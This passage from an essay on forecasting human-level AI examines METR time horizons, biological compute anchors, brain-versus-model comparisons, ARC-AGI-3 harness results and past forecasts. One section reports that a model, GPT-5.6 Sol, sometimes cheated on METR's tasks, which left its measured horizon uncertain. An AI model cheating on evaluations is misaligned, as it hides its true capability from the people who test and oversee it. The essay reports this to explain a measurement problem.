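| Share of tasks AI could do at the start of 2025 | Horizon at which it can do 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | About 3 months |
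| 20 percent | 14 years |
| 30 percent | Millions of years |

The method is sensible, but it needs the starting share to within a few percentage points, and nobody measured it at the time.

Forecasters can avoid the problem in part by extrapolating the share of tasks automated, which has a natural maximum. Kwa does this in his simpler model for METR, but he assumes that AI approaches 100 percent without ever reaching it, so he too has to choose a stopping point. He also assumes that automated tasks take almost no time, so 95 percent automation gives a twentyfold speedup and 99 percent gives a hundredfold one. With the middle value of his automation rate and effective compute growing thirteenfold a year, going from 95 to 99 percent takes nearly two years.

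The milestone may be hard to recognise even when it arrives. *Q1 2026 timelines update* defines it as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A reader asked how anyone would know, since companies don't have to make that choice.

### Where METR's scale runs out

To find a model's 50 percent horizon, METR needs some tasks the model usually completes and others it usually fails. It has nearly run out of tasks that the strongest models usually fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less. METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used for most of 2026, in which only 5 of 228 tasks are that long.

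Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR more often had to guess how long people would need for them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes Cotra's METR colleague David Rein, who is blunter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

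OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different difficulty in June because it sometimes cheated. METR got a horizon of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those attempts. A forecaster who thinks an Automated Coder needs a horizon of a working year has seven and a half doublings to go from the lowest figure and fewer than three from the highest. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model can do it, so how to count those attempts depends on what a score is supposed to show, and more tasks wouldn't settle that.

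Kokotajlo also mentions two smaller faults, which he guesses don't make a large difference. The people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so those tasks probably look shorter than they would if the same people had done all of them. The curve METR fits can also give a *shorter* horizon for a model that has improved on some group of tasks. Within its range, the measure seems fairly stable. In January, METR made new estimates for 14 models on a larger suite of tasks, and most fell within the margins of error of the old ones.

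METR published a longer suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure refers to 50 percent success and the doubling continues, the horizon will reach a working year around mid-2028.

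The longer suite can measure longer time horizons, but less precisely. The human times for METR's new tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because timing people on long tasks is so expensive, the scale will depend more on guesses about how long people take as it extends further.

An index that combines many benchmarks can keep measuring progress after models max out the easier ones, but it doesn't show which score corresponds to human-level ability. Epoch AI fits its Capabilities Index to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, so hard tests can separate the best models after easy ones no longer do. It scales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero and answering every question correctly scores one. A score of one doesn't show that a model can do what a person can, so forecasters who use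 the index still have to decide which value represents their milestone.

### Half the time or four times in five

Half the time is a low standard for an employee, and a stricter one shortens the horizon a great deal. METR's method treats a model's chance of success on a task of length $t$ as roughly

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is then $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. For the 2025 system with a 50 percent horizon of two and a half hours, the 80 percent horizon was at most 30 minutes, a fifth as long, which makes $\beta$ about 0.86.

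METR fits a curve with only two parameters, so its estimates at different success rates aren't fully independent. The 80 percent horizon depends partly on the shape of the curve METR assumed. The same curve would give that system a 99 percent horizon of about 43 seconds, but a forecaster shouldn't trust the curve so far from the middle, where a few badly written tasks could account for most of the failures.

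How reliable an Automated Coder has to be depends mostly on how long it takes to find a failure. If a program can test the result in seconds, a company can run the AI ten times and keep an attempt that works. But an AI that succeeds only half the time may waste more time than it saves if a senior engineer needs a day to discover that its work is wrong. Kokotajlo requires 80 percent reliability. On METR's new trend, requiring 80 percent instead of 50 would delay the working-year horizon by eight to ten months, if the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is the same as in 2025.

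### From tests to work

An AI with a time horizon of one working year on METR's tasks would replace programmers only if those tasks resemble their work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing about that from the benchmark. He relies partly on differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself has listed: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require the model to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes. Lee adds that people at work often have to discover what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

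Programmers who maintain real software apply a stricter standard than automatic tests. SWE-bench asks models to fix problems in existing code and checks the result by running tests. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. If that proportion held for tasks of every length, a model would have to pass the tests on every task to meet the maintainers' standard half the time, and it would no longer have a 50 percent horizon. This calculation overstates the problem, because an engineer can often fix a breach of convention in a few minutes, and human programmers also have to revise rejected work.

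The best data on real tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents finished the company's own research tasks without help. It gives success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. These two rates are just enough to determine the curve above if we use the geometric midpoint of each band, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
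|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. These figures are rough, especially the last row, which is far outside the data. But Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80 percent, after raising the company's number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He gets about nine minutes for Google.

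The kind of work may explain the difference. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds rates of 69 percent for communication and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. If agents nearly always fail at certain kinds of work, and those kinds make up a third of all tasks, they can't reach 80 percent overall however short the tasks are. Length then doesn't measure what makes those tasks hard for agents, and no time horizon on the other tasks, however long, would show that AI can do them.

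Naam finds that METR's trend implies horizons at 80 percent success for today's models that are 33 times as long as the real-work figures for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of that gap probably comes from whose time the researchers count. METR's lengths are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such specialists, a factor of as much as ten in its 33-fold gap would come from that difference and not from how well the AI works. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

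METR's suite understates the horizon on other coding work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the 50 percent horizon on software tasks with easily checked results at around 20 times the METR figure, and considers well over 100 times plausible. The author had expected a factor of four. So a model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's suite might manage tasks that take a person about five weeks in one set of software work, and well under an hour in another. To say where on the trend human-level ability lies, a forecaster has to decide which set a programmer's job resembles.

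METR's November tests included tasks that a program can't score. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that these results didn't surprise him and that much more work is needed. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when nobody can define success or when success takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Faster progress on checkable tasks might therefore not improve models' judgment.

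METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic is the best evidence that test scores do carry over to real work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range for the true speedup as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the current speedup to the company's use of AI. If METR is right, the models are doing useful research at a real company.

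But METR measured the faster progress with another index of test scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

The same study shows why coding uplift isn't yet a firm alternative. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. If their coding had sped up twelvefold, the twentyfold uplift Kokotajlo requires would be less than one doubling, or about four months, away. In August he assumed a twofold uplift, which put the requirement 21 months away.

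### Whether the brain does better

The table converts the doubts about the time horizon into calendar time, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

| What forecasters are unsure of | Factor | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an Automated Coder needs three years or one | 3 | 6 |
| Whether it needs 50 or 80 percent success | 5 to 7.5 | 9 to 12 |
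| Where Claude Opus 4.6 falls in its interval | 12 | 15 |
| How to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 24 | At least 18 |
| Whether to use METR's trend or OpenAI's own tasks, at 80 percent | 33 | 20 |
| Whether an Automated Coder needs a month or a hundred years | 1,250 | 41 |

A brain anchor avoids all these questions because its compute requirement doesn't depend on which tasks METR chose, how it scored them or whom it timed. But Cotra's anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. Even if effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, it would take more than 14 years to get from the lowest to the highest.

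Reaching an anchor also doesn't show that AI has acquired any skill. The largest training runs have probably used a hundred times the compute of the lifetime anchor, but current models still couldn't design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use. A company whose training run reached $10^{33}$ FLOP would have to test the model before replacing its programmers with it, and the results would raise the same arguments about cheating, reliability and realistic work.

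The comparison is closer if both end points are in the same unit. With the power of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues measured, lengthening the required horizon from a month to a hundred years raises the compute requirement by

$$\frac{\log_{10} 1250}{0.454} \approx 6.8$$

orders of magnitude. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, which mark the middle of her range, are six orders apart. A forecaster who is as unsure of the horizon as Kokotajlo once said he was therefore knows the compute requirement no better than someone who takes the brain-sized network for granted and is unsure only about how long its training tasks must be.

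For forecasting the Automated Coder, the brain anchor still leaves more uncertainty than a measured trend does. Forecasters can extrapolate coding uplift instead of the time horizon, and the choice of end point then hardly affects the date. The main uncertainty is the size of present uplift, which controlled trials could measure within a year or so. No experiment on that timescale will show whether Cotra's short or long horizon is closer to correct. The biological anchors also give no separate estimate for programming, because they estimate the compute for everything a brain can do.

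The trend loses most of that advantage when the target is AI that matches experts at virtually all cognitive tasks or has the effects of an industrial revolution. METR's horizons come from software and related technical work, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls its step from AI research skill to general ability very rough. A reader of *Q1 2026 timelines update* asked whether an even chance of expert-level AI by July 2029 meant an even chance that AI could design a complex machine as well as an expert mechanical engineer, and was told "Yes." No series of measurements in mechanical engineering supports that date. The model uses a trend in coding and adds a guess about how far other skills lag behind it. That guess could be wrong by as much as the six orders of magnitude between Cotra's middle anchors. Until somebody measures the other skills, forecasters have no good grounds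 for treating the trend's end point as more certain than the brain anchors.

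## Today's AI systems compared with the brain in size, compute and data

When Cotra wrote her report, no AI system had used as much training compute as her lifetime anchor of $10^{24}$ FLOP. The largest training runs now far exceed it, so people can compare what machines and brains achieve with that much computation. They can also compare network size and the amount of data, and the three comparisons give quite different impressions of how close AI has come to the brain.

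### Frontier training runs on Cotra's scale

As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's public figures was still the one for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. It took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 500 times the lifetime figure. Even the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed gives a lifetime total of only $10^{26}$ FLOP.

Companies seldom reveal how much compute they use, so the true record may be higher. Mertens and colleagues used a figure of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times the Grok 4 figure. Epoch AI calls its estimate of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative. It infers the compute of some other models from their benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used to test how skill depends on compute. Newer models don't always use more compute. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5,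 though Epoch expected GPT-6 to exceed both.

The only estimate of training compute for the closed models of 2026 seems to be an informal one by a participant in the online debate. It is based on how large a model can be and still answer quickly on the chips of a given year, and on how much training compute companies can afford. The estimate for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, is about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

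Cotra's compute requirements assume the methods of 2020, so a forecaster has to convert a later run to effective compute with 2020 as the base year. For Grok 4, with threefold progress a year over five years, that is

$$5 \times 10^{26} \times 3^5 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29} \text{ FLOP}$$

The table shows the same calculation at other rates. Cotra's own rate, the middle of her range, halves the requirement every two and a half years.

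| Training run | Actual compute | At Cotra's rate | At 3x a year | At 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ | $4 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Largest models of 2026 (informal estimate) | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | $7 \times 10^{27}$ | $9 \times 10^{29}$ | $6 \times 10^{31}$ |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, Grok 4's effective compute is about an eighth of the short-horizon anchor of $10^{30}$ FLOP, and the 2026 models have practically reached it. At sixfold progress both are past the anchor, and at Cotra's rate both are at less than a hundredth of it. The result therefore depends more on the estimate of algorithmic progress than on the size of the training runs. AI has not reached the medium-horizon anchor of $10^{33}$ FLOP at any of these rates. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year from the threefold estimate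 for the 2026 models, it will reach that anchor about two and a half years after them.

Using Grok 4 may also overstate the field's position on the scale. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. If they are right, the multiplier of $3^5$ is too high for this run.

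### Parameters and synapses

The same informal estimate puts the largest models of 2026 at about ten trillion parameters, of which they use roughly an eighth on any one token. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, so such a model has a tenth to a hundredth as many adjustable connections. The projected figures are 240 trillion parameters in 2028, which would be within the brain's range, and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031, which would be above it.

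Models much smaller than these already write fluently and answer expert questions. One forecaster concluded from this that the transformer does ten to a hundred times as much with each parameter as the brain does with each synapse, at least when developers train it for as long as they do now. A parameter usually stores 16 bits and a synapse perhaps 5, but that explains only a factor of three.

The brain also sees, moves the body and keeps it alive, so a fairer comparison matches each AI system with the part of the brain that does a similar job. The next table is based on the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex, with 1,000 synapses each. That synapse count is low, and one ten times higher would be just as defensible.

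| Part of the cortex | Synapses | AI system with a similar job | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language areas (6%) | $1 \times 10^{12}$ | PaLM, Google's 2022 language model | $5 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Hearing (7%) | $1 \times 10^{12}$ | Whisper, which turns speech into text | $1.2 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Vision (30%) | $5 \times 10^{12}$ | Stable Diffusion, which generates images | $9 \times 10^{8}$ |

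The ratio of brain synapses to model parameters is about two for language, nearly a thousand for hearing and more than five thousand for vision. Some of this variation reflects differences in the tasks. Whisper doesn't have to work out where a sound came from, and Stable Diffusion doesn't track moving objects. But the ratio varies too much between tasks to show how many parameters a machine needs to do everything a brain does.

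The parameter count matters a great deal in Cotra's framework. She assumed $10^{15}$ parameters, a hundred times as many as the largest models of 2026 appear to have. If ten trillion turned out to be enough, the computation per second and the number of training samples would each fall a hundredfold, cutting the training compute requirement by a factor of 10,000. The short-horizon anchor would drop to $10^{26}$ FLOP and the medium-horizon anchor to $10^{29}$, both of which Grok 4 would already have reached.

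If we accept the framework, either the skills that models still lack need a larger network, or network size isn't the limit and the extra compute has to go into longer training tasks. The parameter counts alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

### What neuron counts say about animals

Comparisons between species give some independent support to the idea that size matters. According to *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons in the cortex tracks animals' intelligence better than brain size does, whether or not one adjusts for body weight. Crows and parrots, for example, are very clever and have many tiny neurons packed into a tiny brain. The essay cites no measurements, though elephants also fit the pattern. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but most are in the cerebellum, and its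 cortex has only a third as many as the human cortex.

It is less clear why more neurons should help with a one-minute puzzle that requires no knowledge. The best guess in the essay comes from research on artificial networks. These networks tend to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they use each neuron for several unrelated concepts. In a larger network, fewer concepts have to share each neuron, so they interfere less with one another.

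The long-finned pilot whale is a problem for the rule that cortical neuron count predicts intelligence. It has about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as a person, but has developed no technology. Defenders of the rule point out that the whale matures faster than a person, lives in a monotonous environment and has no hands. These explanations are reasonable, but they add factors such as training time and data, so neuron count is no longer a sufficient predictor by itself.

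Even a perfect correlation between neuron count and ability across animals would only partly help a forecaster. Brains of different species use similar cells and probably similar learning rules, so other factors are roughly constant and more cells can mean more ability. But a ranking of brains doesn't show where an artificial network belongs in it. To place one, the forecaster needs a conversion rate between neurons and parameters, and the table above suggests that no single rate exists.

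### Ability and total training compute

One simple model avoids the exchange rate by ignoring size. Its author, writing in 2022, proposed that the ability of a reasonably efficient network, living or artificial, is proportional to the total computation of its training:

$$P = C \times T$$

Here $C$ is the computation in each step and $T$ is the number of steps. For an animal, $P$ is the computation its brain does before adulthood. On this account, a small network trained for a long time can match a large one trained briefly, which would explain how language models can work with fewer connections than the brain.

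| Animal | $P$ (operations) | AI system with similar $P$ | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | $10^{17}$ | AlexNet, at $5 \times 10^{17}$ | Name the object in a photograph |
| Cat | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | The largest version of OpenAI's CLIP, at $10^{21}$ | Recognise many kinds of image without special training |
| Raven | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | OpenAI's VPT, at $5 \times 10^{22}$ | Play Minecraft well enough to craft diamond tools |

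GPT-3 comes next at $3 \times 10^{23}$, followed by the language areas of the human brain at $10^{24}$ and the whole brain at $10^{25}$. The whole-brain figure is ten times the lifetime anchor because the author treats the brain's sparse activity as equivalent to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s on an ordinary chip.

The plausible ordering is weak evidence for the formula. The list runs from a roundworm at $10^{11}$ to a person at $10^{25}$, and over fourteen orders of magnitude almost any quantity that grows with the brain would give the same order. The list has only 16 entries, and most of the AI systems are too specialized to test against an animal. VPT also learned from recordings of people playing, which is help that ravens don't get. The list includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations between 2018 and 2022 but acquired no abilities,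 because that compute did not go into learning.

Grok 4's figure is now 50 times the human one, so the formula in its plainest form is wrong. Its author had allowed for this by describing $P$ as a constraint, with the chance of human-level AI rising gradually once training runs pass the brain's figure. He also thought new algorithms might be necessary, and he expected human-level systems between 2026 and 2032. In this weaker version, human-level AI still requires that much compute, but the model no longer explains why some systems that have reached it do so much better than others.

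### How much a person reads

Of the three comparisons, data favors people most. Estimates of how much language a person takes in range from about one billion tokens by adulthood to six billion by age 30, counting talking to oneself. Someone who read nonstop for 80 years at 250 words a minute would read only about ten billion words.

GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so the informal estimate for the models of 2026, with 1.3 trillion parameters active at a time, implies

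$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{27}}{6 \times 1.3 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens}$$

or 170 trillion. That is 170,000 times as much as a person who takes in a billion. GPT-3's ratio was 300. Models have become far more capable since 2020, and their developers have used vastly more text to get there.

Counting bits instead of words reverses the comparison. The optic nerves carry about ten million bits a second, or about $10^{16}$ bits over thirty years. At ten bits a token, 170 trillion tokens contain a sixth of that. But most visual input is repetitive, and people born blind become just as competent at reasoning and language. Visual data therefore can't be essential to the skills forecasters care most about, and the comparison in words seems more accurate.

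People also choose much of their data. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, while a language model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next, much of it redundant. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from choosing what to find out, rather than from learning more from each observation. Developers could give models this choice by letting them act and see the results, which would be easier than making them learn more from each observation.

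### Learning a game without instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests roughly this ability. Its designer, the computer scientist François Chollet, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. In the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), his foundation hoped that the test would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

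Each of the 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. In later levels, the player has to combine what they worked out in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games and keeps the other 110 private, 55 of them for testing commercial models.

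The score depends on actions. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out, a level on which the human baseline is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$ earns roughly

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many would earn 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions.

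The foundation advertises that people can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it, which does not show that any one person could solve them all. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. Because it leaves out those who gave up, it represents successful players fairly but overstates how well people in general perform.

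When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with one test set-up and 99.9 percent with another. The games were the same, but the set-ups, or harnesses, differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next.

Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry only its written notes from one move to the next. If it worked out in its hidden reasoning that clicking a red tile rotates a bar but didn't write that down, it lost that information on the next move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the hidden reasoning between moves and compress the record of the game when it gets long.

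| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed extra reasoning when its memory was intact, but without memory, even maximum effort left it 34 points below its score with memory and no effort. The runs with memory also used about half as many tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved. If the foundation ran all 80 public and commercial-test games at all six effort levels, those 167 are about a third of the combinations, so much of the gap probably comes from games that Astra never finished under the Standard harness.

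The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored under the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since human players remembered their reasoning from one move to the next.

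On that basis, Astra learned the games with less experience than people. At maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used 52 percent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals.

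Astra's best run still cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. So the result shows efficient use of experience, but not of computation.

### What the early scores measured

Some of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.5 to 99.9 percent in six months came from changes in test settings rather than better learning ability. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that retained reasoning and compression tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score with no change to the model.

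Difficulty perceiving the games may also have held models back. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment that rebuilt the logic of five public games in short strings of text. On these text versions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the private games at launch, took a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. Its mean was 29 steps, compared with 47 for people. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise argues in its subtitle that perception rather than planning determines the scores.

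The foundation had rejected that explanation. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97 percent on a variant of one game, so it could evidently read the grid. It scored zero on another game with or without the harness. Perception therefore isn't an absolute barrier, but a model that can read a grid may still misread it in ways that lower its score. The public games are also easier than the private ones, so Gemini's results on the text versions probably overstate how well it would have done on the rest.

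Another concern is that models may be trained on similar games. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models on material from the two earlier ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a version of Gemini that used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without being given the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. This makes memorising harder, but a company could still generate thousands of its own games and train a model to explore them. The model's score would then reflect practice at this kind of puzzle.

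None of this shows how much compute it takes to produce a good learner. Astra played the games after an enormous training run, much as an adult plays them after a childhood, and the brain anchors concern that earlier stage. However, the result does weaken the argument that AI must remain far off because only brains can learn a new task from a little experience.

### Two ways to read the gap

Grok 4 was trained with 500 lifetimes' worth of computation and still can't do everything a person can. This discredits the lifetime anchor as used by a forecaster who expected human-level AI at $10^{24}$ FLOP, but Cotra didn't expect that, since she gave the anchor only 5 percent of the weight.

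The comparison with today's AI systems refutes the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute of the brain anchors, but it has almost no effect on Ajeya Cotra's forecast from all the anchors combined. If training runs have now reached $10^{30}$ FLOP in 2020 terms without producing transformative AI, the short-horizon anchor can be dropped too. Together, the two had 25 percent of her weight. Of the remaining 75 points, 40 belong to the two anchors at $10^{33}$ FLOP, so the median requirement does not change.

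The other reading is that machines' learning methods have room to improve. A person learns using about $10^{24}$ FLOP, so if machines need at least 500 times as much, their methods could become at least 500 times more efficient. Given Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, the 500 could be anything from 5 to 50,000.

Tom Davidson uses human learning in this way in his 2025 model of how far AI research could accelerate itself. The model treats human learning as an intermediate point, then adds a further gap between it and the best that any method could do. A machine might beat people by updating more efficiently, learning from better data or sharing what it learns with its copies. Davidson estimated the size of this further gap by interviewing people for their guesses. He calls the results especially speculative and accepts that his range should probably be wider. One critic thought the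 40-page model looked far more rigorous than such inputs justify.

Comparing the compute that Grok 4 and a human brain use to learn requires deciding what Grok 4 has learned. It lacks some ordinary human skills, but it knows more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any person could learn in a lifetime. If it knows as much as 500 specialists, it used no more compute per specialist than a brain does, and the 500-fold gap disappears. But the gap may be much larger than 500-fold if most of that knowledge is irrelevant to the skills it lacks. The comparison is further complicated by the head start that a child inherits from evolution.

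If the factor of 500 is roughly right, it is useful mainly to people who extrapolate trends, because their forecasts assume that algorithms will keep improving and a trend can't show how much improvement is still possible. If algorithms improve threefold a year, closing a 500-fold gap would take almost six years. If they improve sixfold, it would take three and a half. Human learning is therefore some evidence that algorithmic progress needn't run out before the early 2030s, though it doesn't show that researchers will find the improvements that quickly.

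## How brain-based and trend-based forecasts have fared

Forecasters have used the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive since at least 1970, so a few of their dates have passed and others are close. Shah and colleagues collected many of these forecasts, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* adds several. Legg's 2011 forecast comes from *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016).

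| Forecaster | Made in | Date predicted | Milestone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1970 | 1993, give or take 10 years | A machine about as intelligent as a person | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | A $10 million computer as fast as the brain | Reached |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2020s | Affordable hardware as fast as the brain | Roughly reached |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | AGI | Open |
| Kurzweil | About 2000, again in 2005 | 2029 | AGI that passes a long Turing test | Open |
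| Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | AGI | Open |
| Legg | End of 2011 | Mean 2028, most likely year 2025 | AGI | Open |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | Transformative AI | Open |
| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | Transformative AI | Open |
| Davidson | 2023 | 2040 or 2043 | AI that can do all economic tasks | Open |
| *GATE* | 2025 | 2034 | AGI | Open |

Some of these dates differ between accounts. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, but that was only his date for the hardware. Davidson's model gives 2040 with his preferred settings, and his median is 2043.

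The milestones also differ a great deal, since passing Kurzweil's test is much easier than having the effects of an industrial revolution. In the test, each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine passes if it fools two of the judges. On Metaculus, the probability that a machine will pass rose from 26 percent in May 2020 to 80 percent in October 2024.

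Good's forecast is the only one of human-level AI in the table whose date has clearly passed, and it missed even with a ten-year margin. He assumed the brain has $10^{12}$ neurons, about ten times the figure Carlsmith uses. A more accurate count would have made his date earlier and the miss larger.

### A "surprisingly good track record"

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors leave Good out of their review of the method, which they think has a "surprisingly good track record". They single out Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg for forecasting well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have predicted.

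No one has built what these three predicted, so their dates look good only compared with other forecasts. Kurzweil's 2029 seems impressive because many forecasters now expect AGI around 2030. If it arrives in 2050 instead, 2029 will look like a miss, much as Good's 1993 does today.

People may also remember these forecasts because they happen to agree with current opinion. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 AI predictions, many of which put AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. If people keep predicting AI about twenty years ahead, somebody will have been nearly right whenever it arrives. One such prediction that failed was the economist Herbert Simon's in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

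Kurzweil and Legg deserve some credit for keeping their dates. Around 2000, both forecast a date in the late 2020s. Legg gave nearly the same date at the end of 2011, when someone who always said "in twenty-five years" would have moved on to 2036.

Legg also gave a probability distribution for human-level AI. A lognormal distribution that starts at the end of 2011, with a mean of 2028 and a peak in 2025, gives a little under 50 percent for arrival by the end of 2026, so the absence of human-level AI so far counts very little against his forecast. His prediction of an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years is too vague to grade.

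AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median forecast of 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Legg's mean of 2028 will be closer than the 2016 median if such machines arrive before the middle of 2044. This supports the AI Futures verdict, but only against one group of contemporaries and only if the machines arrive that soon.

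The hardware forecasts are easier to judge, and they were good. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that Kurzweil expected computers to reach $10^{16}$ calculations per second by 2020. A hundred of the V100 chips described earlier would have provided that speed for about $1 million. Moravec expected personal computers to reach $10^{14}$ instructions per second by about 2030, and a gaming computer of 2023 came close.

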